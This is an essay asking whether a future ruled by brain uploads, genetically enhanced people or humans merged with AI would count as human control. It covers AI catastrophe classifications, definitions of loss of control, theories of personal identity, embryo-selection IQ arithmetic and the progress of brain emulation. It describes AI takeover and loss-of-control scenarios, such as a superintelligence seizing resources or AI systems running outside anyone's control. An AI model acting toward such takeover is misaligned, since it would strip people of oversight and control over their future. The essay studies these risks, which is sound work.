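# Uploads, Enhanced Humans and Human-AI Mergers: Would Their Rule Count as Human Control?

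## Sorting AI futures by who ends up in control

Researchers who study catastrophes from artificial intelligence (AI) often sort the possible outcomes by who holds power afterwards. Most outcomes fall into three groups. In an AI takeover, AI systems end up with most of the world's power. In a human takeover, a small group of humans gets it, usually by using AI. In the third group, companies, markets and machines still produce decisions, but nobody controls the overall course of events or is able to take control of it.

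Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagined two kinds of takeover. In one, the makers of a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the other, a small group of people controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals, shaping the world to the group's own idiosyncratic values. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a world with nobody in control, where an automated economy keeps running to no purpose, has no need of people and gradually pushes them out of existence. Passive loss of control could also leave nobody in control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes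 this as people handing important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure and because they trust the systems' judgement.

Sorting AI futures by who ends up in control can help with preventing disasters. Turchin and Denkenberger, who study global catastrophes, reason that the agent behind a disaster shows whether prevention has to target scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI itself. The sorting usually carries a judgement as well, since "human control" tends to name the outcome worth protecting. But it assumes that an observer could tell whether the rulers of a future world are humans or AI systems. Software copies of human brains, people with hugely raised mental powers, and people who have fused with AI systems would all be human in some respects and not in others, so it is unclear which group a world under their rule belongs in.

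### What it is to be in control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write at length about losing control rarely say what control is. They have a point, as an AI policy practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) also finds loss of control "poorly defined to date". Chin and colleagues define being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion.

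The conditions exclude some easy cases. Faster-than-light travel is impossible, so aiming for it is not control. Someone who plans to win the lottery without cheating has a possible goal but no reliable way to reach it. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen whatever people do. Under this definition, choosing goals also matters as much as reaching them. If all of a population's wishes came true but another party chose those wishes, the population would have only half of what control requires.

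Control in this sense always belongs to someone, at some level. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets the routes and schedule, while each driver decides how to drive the route and hand over the parcels. The company and the driver control different things, so a driver can lose control of a morning's work without the company losing control. To say whether there is still control, one must specify whose control, and over what. The three-way sorting concerns the highest level, control over the long-run future, which is the lasting ability to set goals for civilisation and reliably achieve them.

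Four things have to be in place for that ability to exist:

- The ruler must be able to set goals and later change them.
- The ruler's means of acting must form a working loop, which senses what is going on, decides what to do and intervenes.
- Those means must have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way (cyberneticists call this requisite variety).
- The goals of the subordinate parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

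Chin and colleagues hold that humans can lose control without AI acquiring it. If fake, AI-generated evidence swamps the courts, for example, judges lose some control over their cases, but the software that produced the evidence doesn't gain any. Bales similarly distinguishes being incapacitated by AI from being dominated by it. Nobody being in control is therefore a third possibility, alongside human control and AI control.

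Under this definition, any actor that can set goals can be in control, whether it is biological, cyber-physical, social or a mixture of these. Chin and colleagues explain in a footnote that they deliberately leave the actor's material nature open, to allow for different courses of AI development and different philosophical views about what can set a goal. They would even count an AI system that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way, without proof that it is conscious. A copied brain or a person fused with an AI could therefore be in control in the full sense. Whether that control would be *human* is a separate question, and the answer may depend on whose loss of control one measures, because people who remained unaltered could have lost control in the same world.

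### Emulated, enhanced and merged rulers

A brain emulation, or upload, is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. On Bostrom's stricter account, a successful upload would preserve the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness, though no observer could tell from behaviour alone whether consciousness had been preserved.

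Suppose a company scans its founder's brain and creates an emulation that remembers her childhood in Leeds, thinks faster than she did, and copies itself whenever there is work to do. Forty years later, the founder is dead and the copies make every major decision. They manage the largest firms, draft the laws and command the armed forces, while billions of unmodified biological humans live comfortably but decide nothing of importance.

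Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's mental abilities well beyond the present human range by genetic, medical or technical means. In one scenario, wealthy parents choose and edit their children's genes, and each generation does the same until their descendants can follow arguments that nobody else can. These descendants win fair elections and come to fill every senior office. Unmodified voters can still vote them out, but they don't understand the issues well enough to judge them.

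In a human-AI merger, a person and an AI system are so closely joined that they think and act as one unit. For example, each minister in a cabinet might have an implant that links the brain to an AI system. The system would retrieve facts, weigh options and suggest conclusions, and the minister would experience the result as his own thinking. If the link failed, he would be unable to explain a treaty he had approved hours earlier.

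The cases overlap. An emulation with extra processing power is also an enhanced mind, and a merger is a technical enhancement that involves a second thinker. But each case is hard to classify for a different reason. The enhanced politicians look like a human takeover, though winning elections may not count as a takeover. The copies from Leeds could be classed as an AI takeover, if we see them as software running the world, or as a human takeover, if we see them as one woman running it. In the case of the merged cabinet, it is hard to tell even how many rulers there are.

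### Where earlier classifications put them

The trouble is older than the present interest in AI. Bostrom had an upload seizing the world on his list in 2002, and he dealt with it by sorting on something other than the ruler. An existential risk, in his definition, is one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The victim in that definition is intelligent life from Earth, which need not be human, and it gives him four classes:

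| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster |
| Crunches | Human life continues, but never develops into posthumanity |
| Shrieks | Some form of posthumanity arises, in an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses the things that people value |

By posthumanity he means a society of beings highly enhanced by technology, with much greater intellectual and physical capacities and much longer lives, "that we might one day be able to become". His scheme therefore treats failing to reach enhancement, rather than enhancement itself, as a catastrophe. A world government of unmodified humans that permanently stopped technological progress would count as a crunch, even though humans would be firmly in control.

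Takeover by an upload is a shriek. In this scenario, uploads arrive before human-level AI. Once a mind is software, others can enhance it by running it faster, adding computing resources or streamlining its architecture. Past some point, the enhanced upload finds ways to make itself smarter, and each smarter version is better at making further improvements. If this happens suddenly, a single upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everybody else stays at roughly the human level. It can then stop anyone else from uploading, and the posthuman world reflects the preferences of one egoistical mind.

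Bostrom lists this scenario under the same heading as a badly programmed superintelligence that carries out its faulty goals and an intolerant world government, perhaps formed by the few people who control the first superintelligence. The three-way sorting would separate these scenarios. Bostrom groups them because each would realise only a small part of what a good posthuman world could contain. The word "egoistical" matters because a generous upload with the same power, which let others upload and live as they liked, need not produce a shriek.

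Bostrom admits that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Sorting futures by who rules looks easier, since people who disagree about the good life might still agree about who won, but it works only if everyone can recognise a human ruler. Bostrom's own text is unclear on this point. In a footnote, he says that a future in which a badly programmed superintelligence holds humanity back indefinitely would be a shriek if the superintelligence itself counted as some form of posthumanity. Posthumanity, the category of things we might become, might therefore include a machine that no human ever became.

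Bostrom's category of "whimpers" comes closest to a future with nobody in control. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly and modify themselves at will, so evolution would speed up. Agents who spent resources on unproductive things they valued would lose ground to agents who did not, and no one would have chosen the result. Bostrom treats uploads and machines alike in this argument, so an upload's human origin would not protect it. Elsewhere he lists intelligence augmentation among the technologies worth promoting because they reduce risk, though he grants that it could make evil people better at pursuing their ambitions. He also says, without arguing for it, that reaching superintelligence through uploading might turn out to be important.

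Turchin and Denkenberger do sort AI catastrophes by agent. One axis of their grid is the power of the AI, from present narrow systems to an AI that spans the galaxy. The other is the source of the disaster: human error or malice, the AI itself, a clash of many agents, or no agent at all. Their scope is narrower than Bostrom's because they count only human extinction and the end of civilisation, not the distortion of human values. Altered humans appear in three separate places in their classification.

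Their discussion of human-level AI includes uploading as one way to build it, so a copy of a person counts as a type of AI. They single out the danger that uploads might be philosophical zombies, which behave like conscious people but feel nothing. In that case, if everybody uploaded, the world would look enjoyable but contain no experience. They rate this risk as low, and add that uploads might instead differ slightly from their originals in experiences, values or behaviour. The grid lists the replacement of humans by non-sentient simulations among the disasters without an agent.

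Turchin and Denkenberger mention hybrids in a single sentence, in a passage on robots gradually replacing people. They borrow from ecology the idea that a species is in more danger from competitors that shrink its niche than from predators, and suggest that "genetically modified human-robot hybrids" could be such competitors. This treats hybrids as rivals to humanity, not as part of it. Elsewhere, among the failures of benevolent AI, they discuss an AI that redesigns people's brains, and worry that we could lose traits that make us human, like love or creativity. A few lines later they list the opposite failure, an AI that stops human values from evolving naturally into some post-human condition. The two worries are compatible if what matters is whether people change by their own will, but that is a different test from whether the people at the end are human.

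They also note that an AI might face the same question of who counts as human. An AI instructed to benefit humans could, for example, wrongly include animals or computers, or include only white males. Acting on that mistake could lead it to wipe out humanity.

The wording now circulating among governments does not remove the difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert assessment, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems run "outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The 2025 edition, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise*, had the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording is more definite about how hard recovery would be but keeps the word "anyone". A dictator whose AI systems obey him falls outside the definition, because someone controls them. Whether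 the world of the copies from Leeds meets the definition depends on what the copies are. If they are people, someone is in control and no loss of control has occurred, but if they are general-purpose AI systems, they operate outside everyone else's control and the definition fits them well.

Other definitions of loss of control name a narrower party as the one losing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* defines it as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, reproduced in *Signals in the Noise*, refers instead to the human operator. These definitions work well for an engineer with a misbehaving system, but they help less with a ruler who was once a person, because such a mind may escape its developers' control and still control itself.

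### Six things "human" could mean

Much of the disagreement about these futures arises because "human" in "human control" can mean at least six things. The founder's copies, the enhanced politicians and the merged cabinet each count as human in some of these senses but not in others.

- Species membership: the rulers are biological members of *Homo sapiens*.
- Survival of present persons: the rulers are people alive today, who have lived on in some form.
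- Descent from human minds: the rulers' minds derive from human minds, however much they have changed since.
- Human decision-making: human thought, and not an AI system attached to it, settles what happens.
- Human values: the rulers pursue what humans care about, whatever the rulers are made of.
- Authority accepted by those ruled: the people who stayed unmodified recognise the rulers' right to decide for them.

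## Species membership and enhanced people

The plainest meaning of "human" is biological. On the species criterion, control over the long-run future is human if the rulers belong to *Homo sapiens*. A biologist could apply this criterion with a blood sample, without asking what the rulers want or how they came to power. In the three imagined worlds, the enhanced politicians pass because they have human parents and human bodies. The founder's copies fail because they have no bodies. The ministers with implants pass because an implant, like a pacemaker, doesn't change a person's species.

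Those answers are useful only if species is what people care about when they worry about losing control. Writers on AI catastrophe often say they fear for "us" or "humanity" without defining either term. Whether the species criterion captures that fear depends on what "we" are.

### Whether we are animals or minds

In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli assumes that "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same beings in discussions of AI risk, whatever those beings turn out to be. People care about humanity's future at least partly because it is their own, and he thinks this self-interest is enough to justify the concern. Deciding which events threaten humanity therefore requires some view of what kind of thing we are.

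He considers two families of views. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism. On one version we are essentially *living* organisms and stop existing at death, while on another a corpse is still one of us. The psychological approach holds that we are minds or selves. If machines keep an organism alive after all memory and experience have gone, the person seems to have ended while the organism survives. Brain transplants also lead many people to this view. If a surgeon moved your brain into another body and your mind went with it, you would probably say that you had changed bodies. Psychological theorists disagree about which mental states count, how many must carry over from day to day, and whether they must stay in the same brain.

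Animalism fits the species criterion, but that criterion is too narrow for many people who study existential risk. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage causes all our successors to develop heritable traits, and that biologists rightly classify them as a new species. These successors speak some of our languages, appreciate most of our culture and improve on our technology. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, but he suspects that at least some people in the debate would deny that *we* had gone extinct. Those people need a description of "us" that includes descendants like these but excludes dangerous AI systems.

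So he defines a property, H, which a being has if it is either a member of *Homo sapiens* or some other kind of biological organism properly related to *Homo sapiens*. The relation can be ancestry, and can also include cultural inheritance, such as keeping the abilities needed to appreciate and develop what we have made. An AI catastrophe would then be an event that threatens the beings who have H. The enhanced politicians have H, and so would their distant descendants, even if biologists classified them as a new species.

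H causes trouble for anyone who thinks that a person could survive uploading. The argument runs as follows:

1. On most psychological theories we have H now, but only as a contingent fact about us, like having brown hair.
2. We could therefore lose H and go on existing, for instance by moving into a computer or by slowly replacing our bodies with non-biological parts.
3. A future in which nobody has H is then not necessarily a future in which we have ceased to exist or lost our potential.
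4. A definition of risk to "us" in terms of H would count some survivals as extinctions, so it is at best inaccurate.

Anyone who believes in uploading has to give up either that belief or the definition. Sauchelli thinks this problem applies to a number of transhumanists (people who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits), presumably including Bostrom.

Someone who thinks that we are minds can still avoid the choice by holding that minds like ours need biology. If the laws of nature allow the relevant mental states only in a biological nervous system, a modified property, H*, which adds such a nervous system to the definition, would pick out the right beings. A critic may object that having a nervous system would still not be what *makes* something one of us. Sauchelli answers that a definition need not explain that, so long as it covers the right beings. But this view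 rules out uploading, so it doesn't help the people who had the difficulty in the first place.

Animalists can include H in their account of what we are, though Sauchelli wonders whether such an open-ended, either-or property could be anybody's nature. They must then accept a harsh conclusion about another of his cases, in which the environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can survive only by gradually replacing their bodies with artificial material, leaving the upper parts of their brains intact. The procedure works, and the survivors may even return to biological bodies later. On the animalist view, humanity still went extinct during the treatment, because too little of the original organisms' organisation carried through. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and says that those who do should stop describing AI as a threat to us as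 beings who essentially belong to *Homo sapiens*.

His paper is about who could be the victim of a catastrophe, which is a slightly different question from who rules. A person could consistently believe that she would survive as an upload and that a world run by uploads would not be under *human* control, because "human" is the name of a kind of animal. But if uploads can be some of us, their rule might be our own rule, and she needs a reason to mind that the rulers are no longer animals.

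### Successors, and the case for human bodies

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that if we somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "the term 'humanity' in my definition should be taken to include them". In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. Bostrom, too, sees no reason to think that the biological idea of a species matches what we have reason to value.

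Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues about value rather than the meaning of "human". She starts from the simple definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Because the universe will eventually run down, extinction is certain, so only premature extinction can count. She also argues that the species as such should not matter, since if our descendants evolved into a distinct species, that alone would be no cause for concern. Even replacement by genetically enhanced posthumans or by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the replacements have what she thinks makes humans special, namely intelligence and a high degree of sentience. Her best definition in terms of extinction therefore refers to "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

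Ord's and Greaves's views sound alike, but they lead to different answers about who rules in some futures. On Ord's usage, a world run by AI systems that respond to moral reasons would be a world run by humanity, so a takeover by those systems would count as human control. On Greaves's account, the same world could turn out well and still be an AI takeover. She asks whether replacement would be bad, and her argument does not imply that the replacements would be human.

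In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns wants to keep human bodies in the definition of humanity, although she agrees that belonging to the species is not enough. She describes several futures in which *Homo sapiens* survives but, in her view, humanity does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves people who can feed themselves but are too few to rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, every human being lives a wretched life. Each of these worlds lacks reason, culture or flourishing, so she includes all three in her definition.

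Finneron-Burns notes that if humanity consisted only of abilities and achievements, as some hold, uploads or conscious AI systems could carry it on without any human beings. As an example of how far such reasoning can go, she cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial beings, since they would live much better lives. She expects many people to reply that it matters that *humans* do the reasoning and flourishing, and she defends that reply with Bernard Williams's distinction between objective and subjective value. It may matter to us that our own kind makes scientific discoveries, because of the kinship we feel, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would end if uploads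 replaced us, even if they could do everything we can, and she thinks this would be no better than human extinction.

Sauchelli accepts that people may feel such kinship, but argues that the mere fact that they feel it is not a good reason to choose one policy over another. We would need a strong reason to think that kinship *should* matter to us, and he finds none in her paper.

He may be demanding too much. In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If Handfield is right, attachment is the normal kind of reason for wanting our species to continue, and requiring something deeper would rule out most of the reasons there are. But people's attachments aren't limited to their own species. A woman who loves her enhanced granddaughter has a reason to want her to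 flourish, even if biologists classify her as a member of another species.

Kinship is also a weaker reason for wanting humans to be in control than for wanting humans to survive. Someone may reasonably want human beings to exist in a thousand years, but that feeling gives her little reason to accept any particular humans as her rulers, and many people in history have had good reason to fear human rulers.

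### What embryo selection can add

Among altered rulers, enhanced people most easily meet the species criterion, so it matters how different from everyone else they could become. Embryo selection is the method already on sale. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each and ranks the embryos on some trait using a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose which embryo to implant.

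The average gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo, compared with choosing at random, is:

$$G = i_n \times r \times s$$

Here $i_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ random draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), which measures how far the best of $n$ embryos stands above the average one. The correlation between the score and the trait among children of the same parents is $r$, and $s$ is the trait's standard deviation, or spread, among those children.

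Suppose a couple has ten embryos, the correlation is 0.3 and siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of 10.6 points. The expected maximum of ten draws is about 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 0.3 × 10.6, or about 4.9 IQ points. Each additional embryo adds less, so with a hundred embryos the expected maximum rises only to 2.51 and the gain to about 8 points.

The correlation has to be measured within families, because the embryos are siblings. A score may predict well across a whole population partly because it picks up family advantages that all of a couple's embryos would share. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* explains that siblings allow a cleaner comparison, since they grow up together and each inherits a random selection of their parents' gene variants. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* defends combining genetic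 and family effects for most uses of the scores, but treats embryo selection, which it calls highly controversial, as the case where the within-family figure is relevant. For the same reason, the Astral Codex Ten post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* asks how well the screening companies' predictions hold up between siblings.

The best-known estimate comes from *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014). In its simulation of ten million couples, picking the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 IQ points (summarised in *Choose the best of your virtual children*, 2016). The simulation used a cautious spread of 7.5 points, but the result also corresponds to a correlation of 1, meaning perfect knowledge of the genetic differences it counted, and real genetic scores fall well short of that.

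Estimates of the shortfall vary. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, estimated that selecting among ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would gain about 3 points, and that scores based on common genetic variants could never gain more than about 9. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical post, put the ceiling at 6 points and the scores then available well below it. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a new score in two groups of siblings, including 4,642 pairs from the health database UK Biobank, and found a within-family coefficient of about 0.36 in both groups. The table puts these figures on one scale, using the formula in reverse where necessary to find the correlation each gain would require.

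| Estimate | Gain from the best of ten embryos (IQ points) | Correlation at a spread of 10.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, perfect prediction | 11.5 | 0.71 |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling | 9 | 0.55 |
| The Infinitesimal, ceiling | 6 | 0.37 |
| Score of 2026, within families | 5.8 | 0.36 |
| Best score of 2016 | 3 | 0.18 |

By this arithmetic, the 2026 score gives about half the gain that Shulman and Bostrom estimated and nearly the maximum given in The Infinitesimal. UK Biobank's short reasoning test is also a noisy measure of intelligence, and correcting for the noise raises the coefficient to about 0.46 and the gain to about 7.4 points. The Infinitesimal's maximum may therefore be too low, unless the two analyses treat measurement error differently.

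Actual parents would gain less. A typical IVF patient has about five embryos, which lowers the gain from the 2026 score to about 4.4 points. Some embryos don't survive storage or fail to implant, so the family may end up with its third or fourth choice. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses using the best score of 2016 and data from two groups of patients, and found that they reduced the feasible gain to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. Parents also care about other things. In *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly discussed with Russell Warne why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

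Even the uncorrected 5.8 points is less than the average difference between two siblings, which is about 12 points at the same standard deviation. So one round of selection will not produce politicians whose arguments nobody else can follow.

### Repeated selection, gene editing and adults

Repeated selection might. Shulman first described the technique in 2009, and his paper with Bostrom calls it iterated embryo selection. It has four steps:

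1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and choose those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

A laboratory could fit many generations of embryo selection into a few years, because nobody has to grow up between rounds. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that a dozen rounds could raise a trait by many standard deviations (one standard deviation of IQ is 15 points). Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and thought that sperm and eggs made from stem cells could make very large effects possible.

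According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is step two, deriving sperm and eggs from stem cells. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which mostly reflects the state of the art in 2016 and 2017, estimated that the technique was more than ten years away, perhaps decades, and would cost between $1 million and $100 million. Shulman and Bostrom warn that avoiding inbreeding would require either a large pool of donors or much of the selective effort, and that the children would be less related to their parents than usual and more related to one another.

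The same stem-cell work could allow a simpler scheme, in which a couple makes hundreds of eggs from skin cells and selects once among hundreds of embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicted that this would raise a trait by one or two standard deviations in practice. If only the couples who already use IVF did this, their children would come to dominate the next generation's elite positions.

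Gene editing changes DNA directly, so its gains don't depend on the number of embryos. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants, and each edit adds little. Editing also requires knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence, while a polygenic score needs only variants that correlate with them. According to the same analysis, editing could make only a few distinct changes at a time, and each risked damaging the cell. Writing a whole genome from scratch would avoid the limit on edits but cost around a billion dollars.

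All of these methods apply to people not yet born, and the prospects for living adults are much more modest. *SRG 4*, a set of notes from a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions that one writer would not be surprised if the food supplement creatine added three IQ points. It also describes the Flynn effect, a rise in average test scores of about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, which may now be ending. That rise took generations and lifted whole populations, so it produced no elite.

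### Where a different species would begin

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) defines the AI control problem as the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. One possible answer is enhancement, since humanity could itself become the superior intelligence. One objection is that this would replace humanity with a different species, so humanity would not remain in control.

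For uploads, the objection is right about the biology, since software isn't an organism and belongs to no species. Enhancement is harder to judge, because it would probably come in small steps. Suppose that a couple selects the best of ten embryos and gains five points. Their child is obviously *Homo sapiens*, and is one of the ten children they might have had anyway. If each generation did the same and the gains kept adding up, the family would be a hundred points ahead after twenty generations, even though no human couple in the series had a child of another species.

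A common biological test asks whether two populations can interbreed. Every generation in the series would pass that test with the one before, but the first and last might not pass it with each other. There could then be two species with no step at which the second began. That alone doesn't refute the objection, since a heap of sand differs from a single grain even though no one grain makes the difference. Finneron-Burns, however, uses the same puzzle against defining humanity as the collection of all human beings, because nobody can say how many people it takes. Her own "human bodies" would have a similar problem if enhancement changed bodies gradually.

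The species boundary is vague, but a bigger problem is that, wherever it falls, it has little to do with mental ability. Even after a dozen rounds of selection, embryos would carry only the original donors' genetic variants, apart from chance mutations. People with abilities far above the present range could therefore still belong to *Homo sapiens* and have children with anyone. On the other hand, a rearrangement of chromosomes could stop a population from having fertile children with the rest of us, making it a new species by the interbreeding test, without changing its members' thoughts or abilities.

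The objection is stronger against editing and genome synthesis, which could introduce variants that no human being has ever carried. But even a new species would not necessarily be non-human. As Finneron-Burns notes, scientists use "human" for every member of the genus *Homo*, including the extinct *Homo erectus*, and Sauchelli's H would also cover a new species in the genus. People who say that enhancement would replace humanity are probably worried that enhanced people's thoughts or desires would be too remote from ours. Whether enhancement changes values is a serious question, but we can't answer it by determining which species enhanced people belong to.

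### Enhancing people to make AI safe

Some people want enhancement so that humans can stay in control of AI. *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that repeated selection might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to raise intelligence enough to shift the odds substantially. MIRI hoped that smarter people would solve what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, before anyone built a powerful system.

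MIRI was unsure whether making people smarter would have a good or bad effect. A much smarter humanity might also be wiser and more likely to get the design of AI right, but it could also build dangerous AI sooner. MIRI thought that work on general AI was easier to divide among many researchers than work on making it safe, so more talented researchers might speed up general AI more than safety work.

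Timing is also a problem. An embryo that parents choose in 2026 will turn 22 in about 2049, and repeated selection could not begin until the stem-cell problem had been solved. The plan therefore needs AI progress to be slow or to halt for a long time, and a world that managed a long halt would already have a good deal of control over AI. The cleverer children would not necessarily be wiser, either. Sauchelli defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve one's ends by choosing good means, and remarks that superintelligence need not come with "superwisdom". He is writing about AI, but his definition does not limit the point to machines.

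Suppose the plan succeeded anyway, and a few hundred enhanced researchers designed the AI systems that went on to run the world. The researchers would all be *Homo sapiens*, so if they kept control of the systems, the result would count as human control under the species criterion, whether they had built in everyone's wishes or only their own.

### An elite inside, an emulation outside

The criterion is too generous because people's aims don't affect whether they meet it. It worked well for telling people from machines, but the three-way sorting also has to tell a future that humanity shares from one that a small group has seized, and an enhanced elite could be that group. Its members might descend from a few donors and be more closely related to one another than to the people they ruled, and they would still meet the criterion. Widening it from *Homo sapiens* to H makes no difference to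 them, because they already met the narrower version.

The criterion is also too strict. Suppose the company run by the founder from Leeds had cloned her as well as scanning her brain. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* describes a clone as equivalent to a later-born identical twin. The clone would have a human body and the founder's genes, but none of her memories and perhaps no interest in her company. The species criterion would count the clone's rule over the world as human control, but not the emulation's, even though the emulation would remember the founder's childhood and carry on with her plans. Neither H nor Finneron-Burns's appeal to human bodies would change that result. Ord's wider usage would include the emulation if it responded to moral reasons, but it would also include an AI system that did so and had never been a person.

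## Personal survival and brain emulation

The species criterion excludes the founder's emulation, but the emulation is more likely to count as human if "human" stands for personal survival. On this criterion, humans control the long-run future if the rulers are people alive today, or humans born later, who have survived as themselves, whatever bodies they have. If the founder woke up inside a computer after her scan, she rules the world and is as human as she was before. If the scan killed her and the company then started a program that resembles her, the ruler is a different being that seems to remember the founder's childhood in Leeds but did not live through it.

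Which of these happened would depend partly on how accurate the copy was, which is a question for neuroscience. It would also depend on what it takes for a person to go on existing, which philosophers still disagree about.

### Recording, mapping and running a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe the work in three stages:

1. Record the living brain. Researchers track the firing of individual neurons, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators that they watch through a microscope.
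2. Map its structure after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
3. Run a model. Programmers write equations for the neurons, connect them as the map shows, adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, and attach the model to a real or simulated body.

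Slicing destroys the brain, so if a recording turned out to be inadequate, nobody could go back and make another.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original by any means, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, down to some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary, which is a simulation. It could imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds too little information to determine the state of its author's brain.

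### What researchers had built by late 2026

The largest complete wiring map of a nervous system, by number of neurons, is of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in *A connectomics milestone* after a decade's work. It includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain call modelling it "out of reach".

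Researchers have mapped the wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. The Allen Institute's *Revealing the largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* describes a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing over 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses (the junctions between neurons). That is about 0.2% of the animal's brain, according to Semafor's *Scientists create biggest mammalian brain map ever* (2025). Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, reports that Google researchers have mapped a human sample of the same size, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would need about 1.7 million petabytes.

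Costs are falling quickly, though. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that a full map of a mouse brain could take 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The essay's author now thinks five years and $100 million could be enough. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, use protein labels to give each neuron its own colour, and leave much of the proofreading to software. The author found the idea of human emulation absurd in 2023 and now expects it within a few decades, though not within a few years.

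A wiring map of a brain can't be run as a simulation until someone adds rules for how the neurons behave. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian article on whether such a map is enough to run a brain, describes the rules used in the best-known fly model, published in 2024. Each model neuron accumulates current, leaks some of it, fires at a threshold and resets. The number of contacts between two cells sets the strength of their connection, and a machine-learning prediction sets its type. Every neuron has the same threshold and time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Even so, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activates the motor neuron for extending the proboscis, which real flies do when they touch something sweet. Experimenters tested the model's predictions by using light to activate the corresponding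 cells in live flies, and confirmed some but not others.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced an upload after putting a brain model based on this work into a virtual body, which walked, groomed itself and ate. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body, and hoped to emulate a mouse within two years. When the male fly map came out in September, hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games within days. The neuroscientist Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from sensation to movement, and the maker of the Beat Saber fly admitted that the fly was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

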